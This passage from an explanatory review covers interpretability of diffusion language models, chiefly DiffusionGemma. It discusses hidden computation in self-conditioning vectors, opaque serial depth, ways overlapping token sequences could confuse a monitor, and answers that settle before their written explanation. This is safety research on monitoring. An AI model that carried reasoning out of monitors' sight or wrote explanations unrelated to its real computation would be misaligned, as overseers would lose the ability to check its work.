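where $h_c$ is the component's output and $W_U$ is the unembedding. They summarized each component by the gap between its two highest logits and by the entropy of a softmax over its top ten tokens. A component that favours all ten equally has a gap of 0 and the highest possible entropy, $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$.

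The table shows medians over the 100 most important components for indirect objects and averages for the other tasks. The paper gives neither figure for Dream on indirect objects.

| Task and measure | Qwen2.5 | Dream | LLaMA-2 | DiffuLLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, gap | 2.12 | – | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Indirect objects, entropy | 0.97 | – | 1.81 | 2.01 |
| Greater-than, gap | 3.11 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
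| Greater-than, entropy | 2.17 | 2.29 | 2.26 | 2.27 |
| Infilling, gap | 3.05 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Infilling, entropy | 2.15 | 2.29 | 2.27 | 2.26 |

The DLMs have smaller gaps and usually higher entropy. Kong and colleagues take this to mean that AR models rely more on specialized components, while DLMs spread the evidence over many. In the indirect-object task, for example, one of Qwen2.5's heads strongly favours "Dan", whereas high-scoring feed-forward networks in Dream favour words such as "Browser" and "Kremlin".

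Most of the evidence comes from Qwen2.5 and Dream. LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA differ only slightly, and DiffuLLaMA's entropy is slightly lower on infilling. Qwen2.5's average gap of 3.11 on the greater-than task probably comes from a handful of components as well. Its average entropy of 2.17 is close to the maximum, so most of its components must be nearly as unselective as Dream's.

The size of a component's output also affects both measures, because this version of the lens omits the final normalization. If a component's top logits are 6 and 4, halving its output makes them 3 and 2. The gap falls from 2 to 1 and the entropy rises, although the tokens keep the same ranking. On the greater-than task, the feed-forward network in layer 26 has a mean logit of 198 in Qwen2.5 and 7.6 in Dream, so differences in scale could be very large. Rescaling every component's output to the same length before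 applying the lens would show whether Dream's components are less specialized or just have smaller outputs.

### Probes and steering from Gemma 4 to DiffusionGemma

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* tests whether a tool trained on an AR model still works after the model is converted to a diffusion model. It compares Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma, which use the same underlying transformer. The researchers ran DiffusionGemma with both its normal bidirectional attention and causal attention to separate the effect of its new weights from the effect of the attention mask.

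They first compared the hidden states that the two models compute for the same text. The states became less similar in deeper layers, as measured by both cosine similarity and CKA. The new weights and the switch to bidirectional attention each contributed to this drop in similarity.

Linear probes nevertheless kept most of their accuracy when transferred from Gemma 4 to DiffusionGemma. The researchers trained the probes on Gemma 4's hidden states for 56 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a headline is clickbait, and applied them unchanged to DiffusionGemma. Probes trained on DiffusionGemma with bidirectional attention did slightly better, though this might be due to the model's additional training.

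A probe can still work after a large drop in similarity because it depends on a single direction. Suppose Gemma 4's hidden state is $(3, 0)$ and DiffusionGemma's is $(3, 4)$. Their cosine similarity is only 0.6, but a probe that reads the first coordinate gives the same score for both. The 56 concepts must lie mostly along directions that conversion didn't change. The probes were tested on ordinary text, so they may work less well on the partly random text in the middle of a denoising run.

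Steering directions also transferred from Gemma 4 to DiffusionGemma. For each of 11 concepts, such as happiness, the researchers took the average difference between Gemma 4's hidden states on positive and negative examples. They added this direction to DiffusionGemma's layers 9 to 19 in one run and subtracted it in another. A judge who didn't know which text was which could usually pick out the positively steered one. This is a fairly easy test, since the two texts were pushed in opposite directions and the judge didn't have to rate their quality. But it shows that directions learned from Gemma 4 influence what DiffusionGemma writes, which probes alone can't show.

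### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens assumes that a middle layer already represents a word in the format that the unembedding reads. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, which instead estimates how a hidden state affects the words that the model writes later. For each layer $\ell$, it uses an average matrix of derivatives:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{t'}^{L}}{\partial h_t^{\ell}}\right], \qquad \text{reading} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathcal{N}(J_\ell\,h_t^\ell)\big)$$

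Here $h_t^\ell$ is the hidden state at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, $L$ is the last layer, and $\mathcal{N}$ is the final normalization. Each entry of the matrix gives how much one coordinate of the final hidden state at position $t'$ changes when one coordinate of $h_t^\ell$ changes slightly. Averaging is necessary because these derivatives depend on the prompt. In an AR model, the average covers 1,000 prompts and all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the result is the ordinary logit lens, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes.

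Suppose a middle layer represents "spider" as $(1, 0)$, while the unembedding vector for "spider" is $(0, 1)$. The logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0. If later layers usually turn $(1, 0)$ into $(0, 0.8)$, then $J_\ell$ applies the same conversion, and the score before normalization is 0.8. Readings made with $J_\ell$ are mostly noise in roughly the first third of an AR model, and they can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token.

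One use of the lens is to look for intermediate ideas that the model never writes. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* page gives the example "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" The model has to identify the animal as a spider, but its answer is only "eight". The researchers counted how often such an intermediate word was among the lens's top 20 tokens across layers and positions in Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma.

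They fitted separate lenses to Gemma 4 and to DiffusionGemma with each kind of attention. With bidirectional attention, a change at one position can affect text on either side, so they averaged over every position in the canvas, the block of answer tokens that DiffusionGemma revises. Lenses fitted to one model mostly worked on the other. In a poetry example, the lens readings for both models included the rhyme a line before it was due.

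In some problems, DiffusionGemma's readings also included an operand (a quantity used in the calculation) at a position before the operand itself. An AR model would have to predict the operand at that point because its causal mask blocks attention to later tokens, but DiffusionGemma can attend to later positions, where the operand may already be on the canvas. The finding shows that information moves backwards through the text, but it isn't evidence that the model planned the operand in advance. Replacing the operand with a random token and repeating the pass would help show whether the earlier position was reading the operand from the canvas or predicting it.

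### Reading the logit lens in each kind of model

Even in closely matched models, logit-lens readings need different corrections and invite different mistakes.

| | AR model | Masked DLM | DiffusionGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Next token | Original token at a masked position | Final token at each canvas position |
| Context available | Earlier tokens only | Visible tokens on both sides | Prompt, whole current canvas (including random tokens) and a signal from the previous step |
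| Axes | Layer, position | Layer, position, denoising step | Layer, position, denoising step |
| Corrections needed | Final normalization | Final normalization; exclude the mask token; shift by one position in Dream; supply the noise level in MDLM | Final normalization; supply the previous step's signal when repeating a pass |
| Main ways to misread it | Treating a copy of the input token as a prediction; treating an unreadable layer as empty | Counting visible tokens as successful predictions; mistaking the sampler's order for the network's | Treating a token already on the canvas as a plan; treating a current guess as final |

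## What DiffusionGemma passes from one step to the next

Ordinary masked models pass only tokens from one denoising step to the next. DiffusionGemma also passes a vector for each position, which records what the network has just predicted there. It could therefore carry out a long computation over many steps without any of it appearing in the tokens, which would make the model harder to understand and monitor. Researchers have tested how much of the information in these vectors people can read and how much of it the model needs.

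### The canvas and the sampler

DiffusionGemma generates text in blocks of 256 tokens, called canvases. The network encodes the prompt once, with causal attention, and stores the result. The sampler then fills the canvas with random tokens from a vocabulary of about 262,000, and the network revises them over at most 48 steps. The model then adds the finished canvas to the stored context, where it can no longer change, and starts the next one.

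As in LLaDA, training corrupts text at random noise levels, but it replaces tokens with random tokens instead of masks. The network predicts the original token at every position. A random token looks like any other, so DiffusionGemma has to use the context to identify which tokens are likely to be wrong.

The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* describes a sampler that draws a candidate token for every position, sorts the positions by entropy, and accepts as many as it can, starting with the most certain. The accepted entropies, excluding the largest, may add up to at most 0.1. If five positions have entropies of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.90, the sampler accepts the first four, because 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.09. Accepting the fifth would raise the sum to 0.29. Every rejected position gets a new random token. The sampler repeats the selection at the next step, so no acceptance is final until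 the canvas is complete.

The run ends early if the average entropy falls to 0.005 and the network's top predictions match those from the previous step. A canvas takes about 12 steps on average.

### Self-conditioning

The extra vector is called the self-conditioning vector. For position $i$ after step $s$, it is

$$c_{s,i} = \sum_v p_{s,i}(v)\,e_v$$

where $p_{s,i}(v)$ is the probability that the network gave to token $v$, and $e_v$ is that token's embedding. At the next step, a small feed-forward network transforms this vector and adds the result to the embedding of whatever token now occupies the position. At the first step, all the vectors are zero.

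Suppose the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6, "Lyon" 0.3 and "Rome" 0.1, and their embeddings are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The vector is 0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1) + 0.1 × (1, 1) = (0.7, 0.4). Even if the sampler draws "Lyon", or rejects the position and puts a random token there, the next pass still receives a vector that gives the most weight to "Paris". In the penguin example, such a vector would have carried the first pass's preference for "South" into the second.

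The vector can hold far more information than a token can. Choosing one token out of 262,000 takes 18 bits, whereas each vector has about 2,800 numbers, judging by the size of the embedding table (740 million parameters). The vector is always a weighted average of token embeddings, which restricts what those numbers can be. CSRR, which passes LLaDA's final hidden states to the next step, does not have this restriction.

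The sampler's temperature further concentrates the vector on the most probable tokens. Before computing the probabilities, the sampler divides the logits by the temperature, which falls from 0.8 to 0.4 over the 48 steps. If the top token's logit is 2 higher than the runner-up's, the top token is 12 times as probable as the runner-up at the start and 148 times as probable at the end. Late in a full-length run, most vectors should therefore be close to the embedding of a single token.

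### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed opaque serial depth as a measure of how much hidden computation a model could do. It is the length of the longest chain of operations that doesn't pass through a state people can read. It counts only operations that have to happen one after another, so a thousand multiplications done in parallel add only 1 to the depth. Each operation takes at most two inputs, so a computer can add $n$ numbers in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on, which gives a depth of $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$.

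A network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output has a depth of 9. The first hidden layer contributes 2 (a multiplication and an activation function), the second contributes 4 (a multiplication, two rounds of addition and an activation function), and the output contributes 3. Over ten runs, with each output becoming the next input, the network's opaque serial depth would be 90 if people couldn't read the intermediate outputs and still 9 if they could.

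An AR model writes a readable token after every pass, so its opaque serial depth is that of a single pass, however long the answer. For DiffusionGemma, the figure depends on whether the self-conditioning vectors count as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* gives these upper bounds for a context of 256,000 tokens:

| Model | Self-conditioning vectors | Opaque serial depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
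|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | None | 21,235 | 1.0 |
| DiffusionGemma | Readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma | Unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The last row assumes all 48 steps. Most runs stop after 12 to 16, which would reduce the depth to about a third.

The absolute figures are rough because the automatic calculator that produced them counts a sorting operation that Gemma 4 uses only for efficiency. Gemma 4 31B doesn't need the sorting, which is presumably why its calculated depth is only 13,750 even though it is a larger model. The sorting probably also explains why the ratio is 28.6 and not closer to 48, since it adds more depth when the network processes a long context than when it processes a 256-token canvas.

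Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the user decide what counts as readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fixed rule. A state counts as readable only if pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable output there and nobody has since widened the range of possible outputs or changed the kind of data they represent. By this rule, LLaDA and Dream have low opaque serial depth because they pass only tokens between steps, while DiffusionGemma has high depth because pretraining never gave the vectors it passes between steps a human-understandable meaning.

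Developers can usefully apply this rule before training a model, but no experiment on the finished model can change the result. The measure therefore describes what an architecture would allow. Sheffield and colleagues accept that researchers can often work out what DiffusionGemma's vectors encode, but they doubt that decoding vectors can fully replace readable reasoning, and they expect it to work less well on larger models. To find out what DiffusionGemma actually does with its vectors, researchers have to change them.

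### Cutting the vectors down to a few tokens

The team behind *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* removed most of the information from the vectors and checked whether the model could still solve problems. At each position, they kept a set $P$ of likely tokens with their original probabilities and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. The vector then becomes

$$c' = \sum_{v \in P} p(v)\,e_v + \Big(1 - \sum_{v \in P} p(v)\Big)\,\bar{e}$$

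where $\bar{e}$ is the average embedding of the discarded tokens. If the kept tokens are "Paris" at 0.6 and "Lyon" at 0.3, the last term is 0.1 times this average, and the vector no longer contains any trace of which other tokens the network considered.

They applied this at every position and every step while the model answered coding, mathematics and science questions. Keeping the eight most probable tokens preserved the benchmark scores, as did keeping only the tokens with probabilities above 0.03. At most 33 tokens can exceed that threshold at any position, and usually far fewer do. Stricter limits lowered the scores.

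The model evidently doesn't need the fine detail of its vectors for these tasks. However, the shortened vectors still contain each kept token's exact probability, and a model could in principle use those numbers to carry information too. The scores are also averages, so the discarded detail may matter on some individual problems. The team lists finding such problems as an open question.

### What the surviving tokens were

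Reducing a vector to a few tokens makes it readable only if the tokens make sense. To check this, the researchers had DiffusionGemma respond to 800 user prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, with up to four canvases per response and all 48 steps. They compared each surviving token with the finished text and put it in the first of these categories that fitted:

| Category | Condition |
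|---|---|
| Final token | Identical to the final token at the same position |
| Adjacent token | Identical to a final token at most 10 positions away |
| Similar to final | Among the 50 nearest embeddings to the final token at the same position |
| Similar to adjacent | Among the 50 nearest embeddings to a final token at most 10 positions away |
| Other | None of the above |

With the 0.03 threshold, more than 85% of the tokens fell into one of the first four categories, even at the earliest steps. The vectors therefore seem to consist mostly of guesses about the text at or near their own positions. With the top eight tokens, many fell into "other", particularly at late steps, when the network is often nearly certain of one token and the other seven are therefore close to arbitrary. The team still considers the tokens in "other" a concern because it can't rule out that they carry hidden reasoning.

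The categories are fairly generous. Commas and words like "the" appear every few positions in most English text, so a guess of "the" would count as explained almost anywhere. A token chosen at random would almost never fit, because the categories cover only about 1,000 tokens (21 positions with about 50 tokens each), or 0.4% of the vocabulary. The shares would be easier to interpret with a baseline, such as the same tokens compared with a different response.

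The remaining tokens, up to 15% in the early steps, may also be easy to interpret. If "the film was superb" is an early candidate and the final text is "critics praised it", "film" fits none of the categories, but a reader could easily recognize it as part of an abandoned wording. Nobody has yet separated abandoned wordings from tokens that are harder to explain.

### When one token is enough

A follow-up study repeated the truncation test and found that much of the damage from stricter limits came from the sampler. The model often got stuck repeating one token and never reached an answer. Repeated tokens are easy to predict, so the entropy collapses, and the sampler accepts them all and stops early. DiffusionGemma was already prone to this repetition before its final stage of training. In one example in the technical report, the model derives the energy levels of a quantum system correctly,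 checks the answer several times and then writes closing parentheses until it runs out of space.

The follow-up researchers ran the sampler with 96 steps instead of 48, temperatures from 1.0 to 0.5, and an entropy limit of 0.02 instead of 0.1. With these settings, the model kept most of its performance even when each vector contained only the most probable token.

This is good evidence that DiffusionGemma can solve typical reasoning problems without a hidden mixture of alternatives. It's weaker evidence about the model in normal use, because doubling the number of steps and tightening the entropy limit give the network more chances to recompute, from the tokens alone, whatever the vectors had stored. The model may still need the vectors to finish in 12 steps.

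### Lower-ranked tokens that change the answer

The same researchers then looked for tasks in which tokens other than the most probable one do affect the output. In one, DiffusionGemma had to pick a letter from A to W and then write the letter three places later in the alphabet. It usually picked G and wrote J. Partway through a run, the researchers added probability to H at the first letter's position but left G as the most probable token. One step later, the top prediction for the second letter changed from J to K, which is three places after H.

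They also added several letters at once, all ranked below G. The letters three places after each of them became more probable together more often than chance would predict, so the network seems able to process several alternatives in parallel. A possible explanation is that it represents the alphabet as a circle. Moving three letters along is then a rotation $R$ by 3/26 of a turn, and a rotation acts on each part of a mixture separately:

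$$R\sum_v p(v)\,e_v = \sum_v p(v)\,R\,e_v = \sum_v p(v)\,e_{v+3}$$

Here $e_{v+3}$ stands for the letter three places after $v$. The network can therefore shift a whole mixture with the same operation that shifts one letter. The effect was not significant when the task was to multiply the letter's position by three or to take an absolute value. Parallel computation of this kind may be limited to operations that happen to work on mixtures.

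The researchers supplied the alternatives in the letter task, but in a second task the model developed one on its own. When asked for a word-level palindrome, DiffusionGemma first favoured "All leaves fall when leaves fall all" and after a few steps switched to "All for one and one for all". Only the second phrase reads the same with its words reversed, so the switch corrected a mistake. The second phrase started with almost no probability and became more likely while the first was still the favourite. When the researchers removed the second phrase's tokens from the distribution after a certain step, the switch didn't happen.

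The lower-ranked phrase therefore affected the outcome, and anyone who looked beyond the top token could read it. The researchers had to search for such cases, and they found no example in which the vectors carried out a complicated computation that people couldn't interpret.

### Readable states and unexplained algorithms

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* distinguishes understanding the states of a computation (variable transparency) from understanding how the model gets from one state to the next (algorithmic transparency). The truncation tests concern only variable transparency. Suppose the top prediction for an answer is 9 at step 4 and 8 at step 7. Both states are easy to read, but a reader can't tell from them which of the other 255 positions caused the change.

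For AR models, the gap between the two is often smaller. Language models learn from human reasoning, Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, so the text they write before an answer often explains how they reached it. Each token can also depend only on earlier ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that text diffusion models may lose this advantage even if their opaque serial depth is just as low. In a canvas, the last sentence can influence the first, and both can change at every step.

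The team tracked DiffusionGemma's predictions step by step on individual prompts to find out how it arrives at its text. These are case studies, and the paper doesn't estimate how common each behaviour is.

### Predicting the length first

DiffusionGemma can estimate how long its answer will be before it has chosen the words. When it was asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, after one denoising step it gave the end-of-text token a probability of nearly 100% at every position beyond 55. The finished answer had 50 tokens.

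The probability of an end-of-text token at a position is also the probability that the text has ended by then. If $p_i$ is this probability at position $i$, counting from 0, the expected length is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{length}] = \sum_i (1 - p_i)$$

For a canvas of five positions with end-of-text probabilities of 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1, the expected length is 1 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0 = 2.5 tokens. When the researchers varied the number of sentences requested, after the first step this estimate was close to the final length, and by the third it was almost exact.

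The request largely determines the length here, so the first estimate is less surprising than it seems. The estimate may also partly determine the final length. The sampler accepts the most certain positions first, so end-of-text tokens can fill the end of the canvas early, and the network then has to fit its answer into the remaining space.

DiffusionGemma also departs from left-to-right order when it writes code. When asked for a Python function, it tended to settle the function's name and outline first, then the main loop, and then the comments and initial values that come earlier in the code. However, the follow-up study found that DiffusionGemma still leans towards writing from left to right, as its AR origins would suggest.

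### Correcting an earlier answer

The researchers asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, and told it to give the answer before the reasoning. By step 4, the top prediction for the answer was 9. Over the next three steps, the model worked out the square roots of 400 and 800 later in the canvas, and the answer changed to 8 with much higher confidence.

An AR model can't do this, because it has to commit to the answer before it writes any reasoning. It's less clear how much the example depends on DiffusionGemma's ability to revise accepted tokens. The network had only moderate confidence in the 9, so the sampler may never have accepted it. A masked model could produce the same sequence of predictions at a position it hasn't revealed yet, as LLaDA does when its predicted answers change late in a run.

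The mistake was also small. Eight squares lie strictly between 400 and 800 (those of 21 to 28), and including 400 makes nine. The later text may reflect a choice about whether to count 400 more than a correction of the arithmetic.

Correction often failed in other runs, where the model settled on an early answer and the words around it before it finished reasoning. This was common when changing the answer would have changed the number of tokens, because every later word would have had to move. The researchers suggest that the model can correct an answer only while it remains uncertain about it. That fits the results from LLaDA and Dream, which solved more multiple-choice problems when the sampler held back the answer letter.

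### Smearing

The network sometimes predicts a word before it determines the word's position. When DiffusionGemma wrote a function to check for balanced brackets, "bracket" was a likely token at many neighbouring positions in the function's description before the model fixed its final positions. The researchers call this token smearing, and they saw it most often with line breaks, commas and obvious keywords. It didn't occur when the model continued a numerical sequence in which each term depends on the one before, because the network couldn't predict later terms in advance.

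Any model that predicts each position separately should spread a word's probability over the positions where it might appear. If a word has a 30% chance of being at position 5, 40% at position 6 and 30% at position 7, the correct predictions give it those probabilities at those positions. LLaDA presumably does this too, but only DiffusionGemma passes the spread on to the next step.

Whole phrases can overlap too, which the researchers call sequence smearing. At step 3 of the square-number problem, the model gave about equal probability to a one-digit answer and a two-digit answer, most likely 12. A two-digit answer moves everything after it one position to the right, so the predictions for the rest of the sentence mixed two copies, one shifted by a token. By the next step, the model strongly favored a one-digit answer, and the shifted copy had almost disappeared.

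Overlapping sequences are harder to read than overlapping words, because the vectors describe each position separately. Suppose the canvas could end up as either "red wine" or "white bread", with equal probability. The first position contains "red" and "white", and the second contains "wine" and "bread", each at 50%. The alternatives "red bread" and "white wine" would give the same numbers. A monitor that reads the top tokens would pick up all four words but might not be able to determine which belong together.

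In the square-number example, the two sequences differ in spacing and in the number, but have much the same meaning. The team suspected that DiffusionGemma could also hold two sequences with quite different meanings, but found no convincing case. The palindrome from the follow-up study is closer to such a case, since its two competing phrases have little in common.

### A digit that never reaches the output

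In all these cases, the finished text contains most of what a reader needs to reconstruct the reasoning. The researchers also found a case where it doesn't. They asked DiffusionGemma to continue a Fibonacci-like sequence, in which each term is the sum of the previous two, but to write "Gold" in place of any units digit that is 3. If the terms are 5, 8, 13 and 21, for example, the model should write 5, 8, 1Gold and 21. It needs 13 to calculate 21 but isn't allowed to write 13.

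When DiffusionGemma succeeded, it often put the 3 on the canvas as intermediate working, filled in the following terms, and then replaced the 3 with "Gold". In some failed attempts, "Gold" rose to second or third place in the predictions but never replaced the 3. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much more capable autoregressive model, couldn't do the task without writing out its reasoning first.

The paper describes the 3 as causally necessary for the later terms, but its evidence is the order of events. The network could have calculated the next term from the two terms before the 3, without using the 3 on the canvas. Researchers could settle this by changing the 3 to a 4 partway through, in both the canvas and the vector, and checking whether the next term goes up by one. The letter experiment shows that this kind of change is possible.

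### Answers that come before their reasoning

In the square-number example, the reasoning changes the answer. The model can also settle the answer first and then fill in an explanation to match. To test how often the written reasoning affects the answer, researchers in the follow-up study replaced part of the reasoning with random tokens, held those tokens in place at every step, and counted how often the answer changed. They did this for trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, counting problems, hard arithmetic and problems with several linked steps.

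On easy problems, the answer tended to settle early and survive the damage, while on hard ones it settled later and changed more often. The entropy of the predictions showed the same pattern. Entropy for the answer became low before the written reasoning had settled if the answer didn't depend on that reasoning, and only afterward if it did.

For easy problems, then, the explanation in the finished text is poor evidence of how DiffusionGemma found the answer. As with the early answer letters in LLaDA and Dream, an early answer isn't necessarily a guess. AR models can also write explanations that play no part in their answers, but they write in order, so an explanation placed before the answer was written first. DiffusionGemma's finished text doesn't show whether the explanation or the answer came first. A record of its predictions at each step does, so a monitor could use it to pick out answers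 that settled suspiciously early.

On harder problems, the model commits to an answer later and depends more on its reasoning, but this correlation doesn't establish that early commitment itself makes the reasoning irrelevant. The entropy comparison is also limited to one run per problem.

### Monitoring the finished text

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* tested whether someone reading DiffusionGemma's output can still tell what influenced it. DiffusionGemma did about as well as Gemma 4 on these monitorability tests. In some, the researchers added a hint to a question, and a monitor used the model's written reasoning and answer to judge whether the hint had changed the model's behaviour. In others, the monitor looked for a theorem that any correct solution would have to use.

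The team dropped five planned sets of questions from the tests because at least one of the models hardly reacted to the added material. It also dropped the only test of whether a monitor can catch a model lying about a task the model couldn't do, because DiffusionGemma never lied.

DiffusionGemma also wrote shorter reasoning than Gemma 4 on every test, and the researchers couldn't control for this because users can't set the reasoning length of either model. Longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor, so the difference probably put DiffusionGemma at a disadvantage.

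The number of canvases probably helped DiffusionGemma. Only finished text passes from one canvas to the next, so over a long response the model reasons in readable stages, much like an AR model. With reasoning switched on, its responses averaged about 4,000 tokens across seven benchmarks in the technical report, or roughly 16 canvases of 256 tokens each. The behaviours hardest to follow, such as smearing and erased digits, take place within a single canvas. No one has yet tested monitors on problems that DiffusionGemma solves entirely within one canvas, and a future model with a larger canvas could do much more of its reasoning inside it.
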